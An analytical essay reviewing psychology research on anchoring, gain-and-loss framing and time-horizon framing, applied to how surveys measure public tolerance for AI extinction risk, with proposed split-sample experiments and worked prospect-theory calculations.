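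*An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) reports an experiment in which visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, answered five questions. Two were about paying for public goods: saving 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills, and reducing car accidents in California by 20%. The other three asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest redwood. One group answered without seeing any numbers. Five other groups first said whether each answer was above or below a stated figure, and then gave their own. For the seabirds, visitors offered $20.30 on average when the stated figure was $5, and $143.12 when it was $400.

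The yes-or-no answers shifted too. Only 4.3% of unprompted answers were higher than the highest figure the researchers used, but 21.6% of people who were shown that figure judged it too low. The lowest figures did not have the opposite effect. Of the unprompted answers, 21.5% fell below them, but only 15.8% of people who were shown them judged them too high. Kahneman and colleagues explain a similar imbalance in an earlier study by noting that such quantities can't go below zero but can rise a long way.

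As a result, the yes-or-no answers implied much higher averages than the open answers, about four times as high for the two public goods. The three factual questions showed nearly the same pattern, with a ratio of about three, even though people have no strategic reason to exaggerate facts such as the height of a redwood. This is a good argument against the incentive explanation, although the study covered only five questions at one museum.

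Selective recall can explain the change in yes-or-no answers, because considering $400 could bring to mind reasons why saving the birds is worth that much. Insufficient adjustment doesn't obviously explain the change. If people start adjusting only after they have compared the anchor with their own view, the adjustment shouldn't affect that comparison.

Burone and Leitner (2025) found a similar effect for health in an online experiment. They asked three groups two yes-or-no questions about paying for health, with a different starting amount for each group. Some participants then stated the exact sum they would pay. The starting amount biased these later answers, and Burone and Leitner describe the overall effect as sizeable.

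Tolerances for risk can't go below zero either, and many people would put theirs close to zero. If a stated number affects tolerances the way it affects valuations of seabirds, more people will say yes to a stated 1% than would write down 1% or more unprompted, and surveys that state a risk will make the public look more tolerant than it is. The parallel may not be exact. According to Kahneman and colleagues, anchoring requires some uncertainty about the right answer. A person who refuses any risk of human extinction may have no such uncertainty. People may also like to agree to save seabirds because it makes them look generous. Agreeing to a chance of catastrophe doesn't make them look generous, and the wish to look responsible would push answers down.

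*Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that an estimate can change by chance, depending on which respondents are assigned which stated amounts, even without anchoring. A small survey that spreads its respondents over many stated risks would have the same problem.

### Arbitrary levels, orderly comparisons

People may not know what a bottle of wine is worth to them, but they usually know which of two bottles they prefer. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students said whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random device determined whether a sale took place, so their answers had consequences.

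Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. But over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", meaning that an irrelevant number influences how much people value things overall, but their comparisons between those things stay sensible.

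Their explanation is that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine. They would easily reject a price of $40, but they might accept or reject $25, and that decision guides their later answers. If they accept $25 for the ordinary wine, they must be willing to pay at least that much for the better one. Their later answers then seem to reflect a settled preference, although the first answer was close to arbitrary.

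In another experiment, 132 people listened to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. Some of them then said whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. To hear more of the noise, the 10-cent group later asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60. A group that had seen no price asked for about 44, so the high anchor had a bigger effect than the low one, as in the seabird study. All the participants had just heard the noise, so unfamiliarity can't explain the result.

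One way to compare these experiments is to divide the difference between two groups' answers by the difference between the anchors they saw. The result is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if answers move as far as the anchors do. In 1995, Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman applied this measure to each group's median answers to 20 factual questions and got a typical value of 0.49. The figures below for the seabirds, the house, the redwood and the noise use means instead, so the comparison is rough.

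| What people judged | Anchors | Typical answers | Shift in answers ÷ gap between anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| African share of UN members | 10% and 65% | 25% and 45% | 0.36 |
| Height of the tallest redwood | 180 and 1,200 feet | 282 and 844 feet | 0.55 |
| Value of a house, judged by estate agents | $119,900 and $149,900 | $114,204 and $128,754 | 0.49 |
| Payment to save 50,000 seabirds a year | $5 and $400 | $20.30 and $143.12 | 0.31 |
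| Payment for hearing an unpleasant noise | 10 and 50 cents | 40 and 60 cents | 0.49 |

Anchors influence hypothetical answers more reliably than real spending, so they may affect actual prices less than these results suggest. But every answer in a survey of acceptable AI risk is hypothetical, so there is little reason to expect anchors to affect those answers less.

Coherent arbitrariness would also explain the odds-format follow-up, in which the public's estimates of extinction risk fell sharply but the ratio between their estimates for extinction from any cause and extinction from AI hardly changed. Those estimates were of how likely extinction is, not how much risk is acceptable. If coherent arbitrariness also applies to acceptable risk, people would name very different levels depending on the first number they see, but would consistently accept less risk of extinction than of a disaster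 that kills 10 million people.

People can rank two problems differently when they judge them separately than when they choose between them. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people stated separately what they would pay to address environmental and public health problems. When their amounts for an environmental problem and a health problem differed, only 41% would pay more for the health problem. Other people had to choose whether to keep an environmental project or a health project, and 66% of their answers favoured health. The ranking was much more stable across the two methods for problems of the same kind, such as two environmental problems. So people might rank two AI disasters consistently, but their ranking of an AI disaster against an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could depend on the method.

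### A test with three stated risks

No research paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to include an experiment that randomly varies the probability stated in a question about acceptable AI risk. The Australian question about climate and lifespan gave every respondent the same figure, 1%. Kestin and Soares asked about likelihood and showed their whole audience the same ranges. We therefore can't tell from either survey how different numbers would have affected the answers.

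A split-sample experiment could test fairly cheaply whether the risk stated in a question changes the risk people say they would accept. Three groups would read about the same benefit and the same catastrophe. One group would be asked whether they would accept a 1% risk, another a 0.01% risk, and the third a risk of 1 in a million. The survey could write these as 10,000 in a million, 100 in a million and 1 in a million, so that differences in format don't affect the answers. The three groups would then write down the highest risk they would accept, also as a number in a million. A fourth group would write down this number without first seeing a stated risk. Finally, all four groups would list the reasons that came to mind and answer a question that contains no numbers, such as whether governments should slow AI development.

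The fourth group is essential for testing whether anchoring occurs. Even without anchoring, more people should accept a risk of 1 in a million than a risk of 1%, because it is smaller. Anchoring would make the share who accept a stated 1% larger than the share of the fourth group who write down 1% or more, and it would make the later written answers depend on the number people saw first.

| If this is true | Highest risk people write down | Other results to expect |
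|---|---|---|
| People have a settled tolerance | The same in all four groups | The share accepting each stated risk matches the fourth group's written answers |
| They adjust too little from the stated risk | Bunched around the stated risk: a little below it after a "no", a little above it after a "yes" | Little change in the yes-or-no answers themselves |
| They recall reasons that fit the stated risk | Highest in the 1% group | The 1% group lists more reasons to take the risk and is less keen to slow AI down |
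| The stated risk changes how big numbers feel | Highest in the 1% group | All groups list similar reasons and are equally keen to slow AI down |
| They take the stated risk as a hint | Highest in the 1% group | The effect shrinks if the survey explains that a computer picked the number at random |

Several of these could be true at once, and some people might adjust from the anchor while others take it as a hint. Coherent arbitrariness is compatible with any of the last four rows. To test for it, the survey would also ask what risk of extinction people would tolerate. If the 1% group gives much higher numbers than the other groups for both outcomes, but all the groups lower their answers by about the same factor for extinction, then the amount of risk people say they would accept is arbitrary, but how much less they accept for extinction is not.

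The earlier experiments give only a vague idea of how large the effect would be. If answers move by 0.3 to 0.55 of the gap between anchors, as in the table of past results, the group that saw 1% would name risks about 0.3 to 0.55 percentage points higher than the group that saw 1 in a million. That difference is several thousand times the risk named by someone in the second group who answers 1 in a million. But people may think about tiny risks in ratios. In the seabird study, an anchor 80 times as high made the average offer seven times as high. If the same proportional relationship held for anchors that differ by a factor of 10,000, the answers would be about 60 times as high.

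Experimenters should also count answers of zero separately, because a median of zero in every group would hide any effect of the stated number on people who gave other answers.

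## Experiments on gain and loss wording

For more than forty years, psychologists have tested equivalence framing by describing the same outcomes as gains to some people and as losses to others, mostly in imaginary choices about disease, money and food. These experiments measure which option people choose or how much they like it, but not how likely they think an AI catastrophe is or how much AI risk they would accept, so their results apply to tolerance of AI risk only by analogy.

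### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked university students to imagine the United States preparing for an unusual disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. The students chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

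| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

Both rows describe the same choice, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among physicians and university faculty.

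Later experiments confirmed the effect but found it smaller. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, gave the problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries. The effect was 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original experiment. It was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples, and its size was similar online and in the laboratory, and in the United States and abroad. A replication listed in FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an online record of repeated studies, found the effect with real diseases as well as invented ones.

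*A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, in which 63% of people chose the sure option when they read about gains and 41% when they read about losses. If wording shifted answers about AI by the same 22 points, support for accepting a 1% risk could be 61% under one wording and 39% under the other, in a public that would otherwise split evenly.

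In 2018, Kühberger and a colleague analyzed a large set of framing studies and estimated an effect size of 0.52 after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. That preference usually makes an effect look larger than it is, but the corrected estimate was higher than the uncorrected 0.31 that Kühberger had found twenty years earlier. Framing doesn't always change which option most people choose, though. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a 2025 replication of a related problem, found that 84% of people avoided the gamble when it involved gains and 56% when it involved losses.

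Whether to accept a risk on everyone's behalf is partly a moral question, and wording affects moral judgements too. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, found an effect size of 0.50 when different people read the positive and negative versions. It also found signs of publication bias, and correcting for this reduced the effect.

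### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The wording "200 people will be saved" can lead people to start from 600 deaths and count the survivors as gains, while "400 people will die" can lead them to start from no deaths and count the deaths as losses.

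The value function describes how strongly people feel a gain or loss of a given size. It flattens as amounts grow, so the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. In the 1992 version of the theory, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88. Saving 200 people for sure is worth about 106 units and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so people prefer the sure option. With the same curve applied to losses, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of 195 units and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of 186, so people prefer the gamble.

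Loss aversion means that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The 1992 version of prospect theory multiplies losses by 2.25, and a later meta-analysis of over 600 estimates found an average of about 2. Loss aversion can't explain why people gamble when the outcomes are worded as deaths, because both options are then losses and the multiplier applies to both. It should matter more in trade-off questions about AI, where people weigh a gain, such as a cure for cancer, against a possible loss.

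The theory's last component, the weighting function, turns a stated probability p into the weight that the probability carries in a decision:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

For losses, the 1992 version sets g at 0.69. For a 5% risk, p^g is 0.127 and (1 − p)^g is 0.965. Their sum is 1.092, which becomes 1.136 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.127 by 1.136 gives about 11%, so people treat a 5% risk roughly as if it were 11%.

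| Stated risk | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 2% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.17% |
| 1 in a million | 0.007% |

Cutting a risk from 5% to 0.5% reduces it tenfold, but the weight people give it falls only from about 11% to 2.5%, so it feels like a 4.5-fold cut. Cutting a risk from 1% to 1 in a million reduces it 10,000-fold but feels like a cut of about 550-fold. A respondent choosing among such numbers may therefore see much less difference between them than a safety engineer does.

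The function also gives special importance to removing a risk completely. Cutting a risk from 2% to 1% lowers its weight by 2.3 points, while cutting it from 1% to zero lowers its weight by 4.0. In trade-off questions that pair a delay with a lower risk, as some in SARA 2025 do, more people might therefore support the delay if it removed the risk altogether.

Wording alone can make a reduction look like a complete removal. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about a vaccine that lowers the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when they read that it works in half of cases than when they read that it fully protects against one of two equally common strains. Similarly, "this rule halves the risk from AI" might appeal less than "this rule ends the risk of AI-designed pathogens", even if such pathogens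 make up half of the risk.

### No single prediction for extinction

In prospect theory, people give small probabilities too much weight, which could lead them to exaggerate the risk of extinction. The theory's value function works against this, because people feel very large losses less than in proportion to their size.

An AI system with a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people would kill as many people on average as a disaster that is certain to kill 80 million. Extinction kills 100 times as many people as that disaster, but with the exponent of 0.88 it feels only 100^0.88, or about 58, times as bad. Multiplying by 4.0%, the weight of a 1% risk, gives 2.3, so the small chance of extinction feels more than twice as bad as the certain disaster.

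The result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, extinction would feel only 10 times as bad as the disaster, and a 1% chance of extinction would feel 0.4 times as bad as the disaster. The two tendencies cancel out at an exponent of about 0.70. The exponent of 0.88 comes from choices about money, and there is little reason to expect it to apply to billions of lives. The theory is therefore consistent with the public either dreading a small chance of extinction or caring little about it.

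The weights of very small probabilities are also uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the weighting function is "not well behaved near the endpoints", and people may treat one in a million as zero. The 1992 version of prospect theory predicts that people will avoid gambles with a small chance of loss and seek gambles with a small chance of gain, which would reverse the result of the disease problem. Kühberger reports that the meta-analysis of such problems found no reversal at low probabilities. This finding counts against using the weighting function alone to predict how people will respond to a 1% risk from AI.

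### What the sure option leaves out

The sure option, "200 people will be saved", doesn't mention the other 400, whereas the gamble describes both of its possible outcomes. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read the sentence as "at least 200 people will be saved", which would make the sure option better than the gamble. "400 people will die" could likewise mean at least 400. People who choose differently in the two versions would then be consistent, because the options would differ. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this idea in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, by adding the word "exactly", and still found the effect.

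In early studies, the framing effect usually disappeared when descriptions gave both outcomes, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". But in a 2024 experiment, DeKay and Dou found that some of the effect remained among online participants. Only 97 people had seen complete descriptions, so DeKay repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, assigned far more of them to that comparison, and found that the effect persisted (*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, 2026). Survey designers should still state both outcomes, but they can't assume that this will remove the effect.

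Fuzzy-trace theory, one of the explanations that don't involve curves, holds that people reduce the numbers to their gist. "Some people will be saved" sounds better than "some people will be saved or nobody will", and "some people will die" sounds worse than "some people will die or nobody will". This would fit the disease problem even if people had no exact sense of the difference between 200 and 600.

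Respondents may also infer something from a question's wording. Kühberger describes work by Sher and McKenzie, who found that speakers tend to mention a quantity when it is higher than expected, so calling a glass "half full" suggests that it was empty before. Respondents who read about "a 99% chance of survival" might conclude that the researchers find the risk reassuringly low. That inference would be reasonable, much like taking a stated 1% as a hint about what sensible people accept. But researchers could then no longer assume that the answer reflects a tolerance the respondent held before reading the question.

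### Dividing a budget between disasters

Experiments on existential risk often measure something other than how much risk people would accept. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) tested how well people spend money to prevent catastrophes. The analysis included 2,072 Americans who passed an attention check. Each played the director of an organisation with a hypothetical $100 million to divide among efforts to prevent three independent disasters. They saw the probability of each disaster and how far that probability would fall if they spent the whole budget on it. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would happen.

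Humanity has to survive all the disasters, so the chances of surviving each one multiply. If the chance of surviving one disaster is 4% and the chance of surviving another is 40%, the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% brings the overall chance to 3.2%. Raising the 4% to 9% brings it to 3.6%, so the 5-point improvement increases overall survival more than the 40-point one.

To find the best division, Elga and colleagues divide the current chance of surviving each disaster by the improvement that the full budget would buy. They call the result "complacency". Money should go first to the disaster with the lowest ratio. Spending on a disaster raises its ratio, and once it reaches the next-lowest, the two should share the money so that their ratios rise together. If k disasters are worth funding, each receives 1/k of the budget, plus the average ratio of the funded disasters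 minus its own. A made-up case shows how this works:

| Disaster | Chance of surviving it now | Improvement from the full budget | Ratio | Best share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50 points | 0.8 | 60% |
| B | 30% | 30 points | 1.0 | 40% |
| C | 60% | 30 points | 2.0 | 0% |

Money works equally well on B and C, but only B should get any, because humanity is less likely to survive B than C. The best division of the money raises the overall chance of survival from 7.2% to 17.6%, while equal shares would raise it to 15.9%.

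In Experiment 1, 783 participants each solved six problems from a set of 120. They spread the money too evenly. On a scale of evenness from 0, when one disaster gets everything, to 1.10, when all three get the same, the best divisions averaged 0.83 and the participants' average divisions 1.03. Participants gave more to disasters where money would help more, but they paid too little attention to how likely humanity already was to survive each one. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the answers, with one weight for each consideration. The participants' weight for the effect of money was 80% of what the best divisions required, but their weight for the current chance of survival was only 27%.

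People might have gone wrong because the problems described disaster rather than survival, or because the ratio was hard to work out. In a later experiment, 797 new participants solved the same problems with every number given as a chance of avoiding a disaster. Another 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance, which expresses the ratio simply. Neither change removed the error. Across the problems, the two groups' divisions of the budget correlated at 0.83 and 0.90 with those from Experiment 1. Their correlation with the best divisions was 0.52 in both groups, compared with 0.74 in Experiment 1, so the new wording may have made people's divisions worse.

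These correlations are better evidence than the paper's tests of average shares, which found no difference between the wordings. Those tests could not have found one, because three shares of one budget always average a third. Elga and colleagues also recruited a separate sample for each wording, two of them a couple of months after the first, so the comparison isn't a true split-sample experiment. In the group that saw the multiplying factors, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups, so the people who remained may have been unusually careful.

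The experiment measured how people allocate money, not how much risk they would accept. Participants didn't estimate probabilities, and they couldn't reject a risk as too high. But their mistakes suggest a problem with surveys that ask about AI on its own. If humanity were otherwise certain to survive the century, a 1% risk from AI would lower its chance of survival by one percentage point. If humanity had only a 50% chance anyway, the same risk would lower it by half a point. People who neglect survival chances when they divide a budget may also neglect them when they say how much AI risk is acceptable. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete packages of measures, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, so that they don't have to do the multiplication themselves.

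### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

How much risk people accept probably depends on how bad they think the outcome would be, and a short prompt can change that judgment. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied these judgments in experiments with 2,507 people. They asked participants how bad the outcome would be, not how likely it was or how much risk they would accept.

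The main question came from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Nearly everyone ranked them in that order, from best to worst. These people then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying or that between 80% and 100% dying. Far more people die in the first step, so anyone who chose the second difference found extinction uniquely bad. Parfit thought the second difference was greater because only extinction destroys the whole future, but he expected most people to disagree.

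Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. The table shows the share in each who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | UK sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
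| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions reduce the immediate human suffering, and both roughly doubled the share in Britain. In the American sample, the sterility result could have been due to chance. People seem to think mainly of the victims when they read the basic question, and a catastrophe that kills 80% of people already has most of the victims that extinction would.

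Participants given the reminder read that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed many people and go on to a long future, while extinction would leave no future. Most could have worked this out themselves, so the reminder is close to pure emphasis framing. The version with the happy future goes beyond emphasis framing because it changes the outcomes that people compare.

By contrast, most people who had already made reducing existential risk their main cause found extinction uniquely bad without a prompt. This was true of 24 of the 28 who got the basic question and ranked the outcomes as expected. Wording might therefore affect specialists less than the public in a tolerance survey, though this sample was small and came from people who already held strong views on the subject.

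The happy-future results complicate trade-off questions about AI, such as the Australian one in which the benefits were a solution to climate change and longer lives. A large benefit gives people a reason to accept more risk, but it also makes the described future better, and the results suggest that this makes losing the future seem worse. Offering a larger benefit could therefore raise risk tolerance in some people and lower it in others.

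### Jobs, children and extinction

Much public debate about AI uses emphasis framing. Campaigners choose whether to talk about unemployment, chatbots and children, or the end of humanity. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which of these subjects would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

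The test didn't measure how much extinction risk Americans would accept or how likely they thought extinction was, so its results don't show that they are indifferent to the risk. A person could find extinction unacceptable and still pick a message about jobs, because job loss feels closer or because a petition seems more likely to help. The scores are also relative, so some theme had to come last even if all six moved people.

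One message about mental health, in which the speaker recalls that AI "was a good therapist" until it made them doubt what was real, lowered the average for its whole theme. Each theme had only three messages, so the low score for existential risk might partly reflect the messages chosen. Trippenbach and colleagues report that existential risk ranked worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

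Because the messages describe different harms, the test can't reveal whether people would contradict themselves about a single risk.

### An AI question in two versions

To test for that kind of contradiction, a survey could randomly assign people to one of two versions of a tolerance question. The first describes a loss:

"A new AI system would cure most cancers within ten years. There is a 1% chance that it would cause human extinction in that time. Assume that nothing else threatens humanity's survival. Should the system go ahead?"

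The second version replaces the middle of the question with a gain: "There is a 99% chance that humanity would survive those ten years." The assumption about other threats is needed because otherwise humanity would also have to survive nuclear war and pandemics in the second version but not in the first.

The disease problem is little help in predicting how the answers would differ, because its sure option has no clear counterpart here. In the deaths version, people gamble to escape the certain loss of 400 lives. Someone who turns down the AI system faces no such loss and keeps the world as it is, including its cancers, which they may see as no change. To match the disease problem, the alternative to the AI system would have to be certain to kill 80 million people, the average toll of a 1% chance of extinction, and nobody is proposing such an alternative. People might also doubt that refusal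 is safe, since another company or country could build the system anyway.

A closer parallel is attribute framing, where the wording describes one feature of a single thing, as when shops label beef "80% lean" or "20% fat". Because the negative wording describes the option people are judging, it should make them less willing to accept the AI system, whereas loss wording in the disease problem made people more willing to gamble. Kühberger considers the evidence for attribute framing weaker than for the disease problem but still conclusive. In a meta-analysis of studies about food, positive wording had a large effect on attitudes (0.82) but almost none on intentions (0.05). An answer about acceptable AI risk is probably more like an attitude than an intention, because it doesn't commit the respondent to anything.

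Prospect theory gives a different prediction. Suppose people who read the loss version start from humanity's survival and count extinction as a loss, while those who read the gain version start from extinction and count survival as a gain. In the loss version, the risk lowers the perceived value by its weight multiplied by 2.25 for loss aversion. In the gain version, the risk lowers it by 100% minus the weight of survival, calculated with 0.61, the 1992 value of g for gains.

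| Chance of extinction | Cost in the loss version | Cost in the gain version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 21% |
| 1% | 8.9% | 8.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.39% | 0.59% |

At a 5% risk, the loss version should put more people off than the gain version. At 1%, the wording should make almost no difference. At 0.01%, the gain version should put more people off, because "99.99%" makes people notice that the good outcome isn't certain. If attribute framing is the better guide, the loss version should put more people off at every level. An experiment that used only a 1% risk could therefore show no effect even if wording matters at other levels.

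The test should also include probabilities of 5% and 0.01%, and a third version of the question that states both the chance of extinction and the chance of survival. If answers to that version fell between those to the other two, researchers would have some reason to use it in later surveys.

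## Experiments on time horizons: per year, per decade or per century

The question about a cancer-curing AI system gave a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. A survey designer could also describe this as about 0.1% a year, if the risk is spread evenly over the decade. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether people would accept more AI risk under the yearly description. Studies of time horizons for car accidents and floods measured how people see the danger and whether they protect themselves. For AI, researchers have varied the period only in questions about how likely something is or how soon it will happen, so the evidence on tolerance is again indirect.

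### Converting yearly risk into total risk

Suppose the risk is p in every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The total risk over n years is therefore:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula can also convert a risk over many years into a yearly risk. A 5% risk by 2100 leaves a 0.95 chance of surviving all 74 years. The 74th root of 0.95 is 0.99931, so the yearly risk is about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,440. For a 10% risk over ten years, the tenth root of 0.90 is 0.98952, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%, or 1 in 95. This yearly risk is about fifteen times the first, although the stated probability is only twice as large.

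| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 74 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.0074% | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.74% | 1.0% |
| 0.07% | 0.7% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 1.05% | 10% | 54% | 65% |

For small risks, dividing the total by the number of years is nearly as accurate, and gives 0.068% for the 5% case. It fails for large totals. A yearly risk of 1% comes to 63% over a century, not 100%, because extinction can happen only once.

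News reports sometimes leave out the time period. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* specifies the next ten years, but the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives no time period. A reader who assumed the 10% covered the years until 2100 would calculate a yearly risk of 0.14%, about a seventh of the yearly risk if it covered ten years.

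### When the danger comes all at once

A constant yearly risk suits hazards like floods, where one year is much like the next, but it may describe AI poorly. Many people who worry about extinction expect the danger to peak when AI systems first become capable enough to overpower humanity. If this transition takes five years and carries a total risk of 5%, the yearly risk is about 1% during those years and close to zero afterwards. Spreading the 5% evenly over the years until 2100 gives an average of 0.07% a year, which is too low for the transition and too high for the years after it.

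The difference matters when extending a forecast to a later date. The likelihood question in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security professionals covered the period to 2050. A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 grows to nearly 15% by 2100 if the yearly risk is constant, but stays at 5% if the danger is over by 2050. The respondents' median best guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2032, so some may well have thought that the worst of the danger would be over by mid-century.

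But the danger might not end with the transition. Companies could go on releasing new systems for decades, and any of them might fail, so the risk would keep adding up. Survey designers can't settle which pattern is right, but they can state the total risk and the period, which leaves respondents free to imagine either one. An annual figure such as "0.07% a year" implies that every year is equally dangerous.

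### Car trips and floods

In the 1970s, few American drivers wore seat belts, although belts were cheap and saved lives. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time, and the risk on a single trip may be too small to worry anyone. They reviewed research showing that people's protective behaviour depends more on a hazard's probability than on its severity, and that people rarely protect themselves voluntarily against very improbable threats. They argued that if drivers thought about a lifetime of driving, an accident might seem more probable and more of them might wear belts.

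According to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article that quotes Slovic, the chance of dying on a car trip was about 1 in 4 million, lower than the chance of dying from a year of mowing the lawn. But over a lifetime of about 50,000 trips, about 1 American in 140 died in a car accident, and 1 in 3 had an injury that disabled them for at least a day.

These figures are slightly inconsistent. With a risk of 1 in 4 million on each of 50,000 trips, the formula gives a lifetime risk of 1 in 80, not 1 in 140. The gap may be due to rounding or to many people making fewer trips. But even a lifetime risk of 1 in 140 is nearly 29,000 times the risk of one trip, so the choice of period matters far more than the error.

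Drivers could ignore the lifetime risk for two reasons. Some may never calculate it, and telling them the figure should help. Others may know the figure and still think only about their next trip, which is very safe. Slovic and a co-worker, Norman Schwalm, made seat-belt advertisements that stressed the lifetime risk. Several hundred volunteers filled in questionnaires about the advertisements, but liking an advertisement doesn't necessarily lead someone to wear a belt.

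Floods are a closer comparison with AI because people already describe flood risk per year. A flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) found that people who read about flood risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, saw more danger than people who read about the risk for one year. The study measured perceived danger, not acceptable risk, but people who see less danger are probably also more willing to accept the risk.

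Prospect theory's prediction for AI risk depends on whether people add across years. Its weighting function gives a 5% risk a weight of about 11% and a 0.07% risk a weight of about 0.65%. People who look only at the yearly number should therefore find it much more reassuring than the 5% figure. But people who added the weights for all 74 years would get about 48%, more than four times the weight of the single 5% risk, and should find the yearly description more alarming. The seat-belt argument and the flood result both suggest that people don't add across years.

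### Three extinction questions for AI researchers

The largest AI study to vary the period is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an AI Impacts survey conducted in October 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. The questions concerned how likely various outcomes are, not how much risk the researchers would accept. Each researcher saw one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The shares in the table's last column come from the 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), and the other figures come from the 2024 preprint.

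| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by "future AI advances", no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Caused by "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median for future AI advances was 5% with or without the time limit. This would be strange if researchers had a constant yearly risk in mind, since a 5% risk per century grows to 40% over a thousand years. Two explanations fit the equal medians equally well. Researchers may expect a transition within the century that either ends humanity or leaves it safe, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit and written down the number they associate with "a small but real risk".

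The answers differed slightly, but the medians were equal because so many people answer in round numbers. With the 100-year limit, the share who said 10% or more was about six percentage points lower, a difference that chance would not easily produce in groups of this size. The mean was 1.8 points lower, which could be chance. The limit therefore probably had a small effect.

A ten-year version of the question would help distinguish the two explanations. People who ignore the period should still answer about 5%, while those who expect a transition should give a lower figure, because the researchers' combined forecast in 2023 gave only a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

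Naming a cause changed the median and the mean more than the time limit did. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could end in disaster, so the risk from loss of control can't be higher than the risk from AI advances in general. Yet the group that read about loss of control gave higher answers, with a median of 10%. Perhaps the words "inability to control" made a particular scenario easier to imagine.

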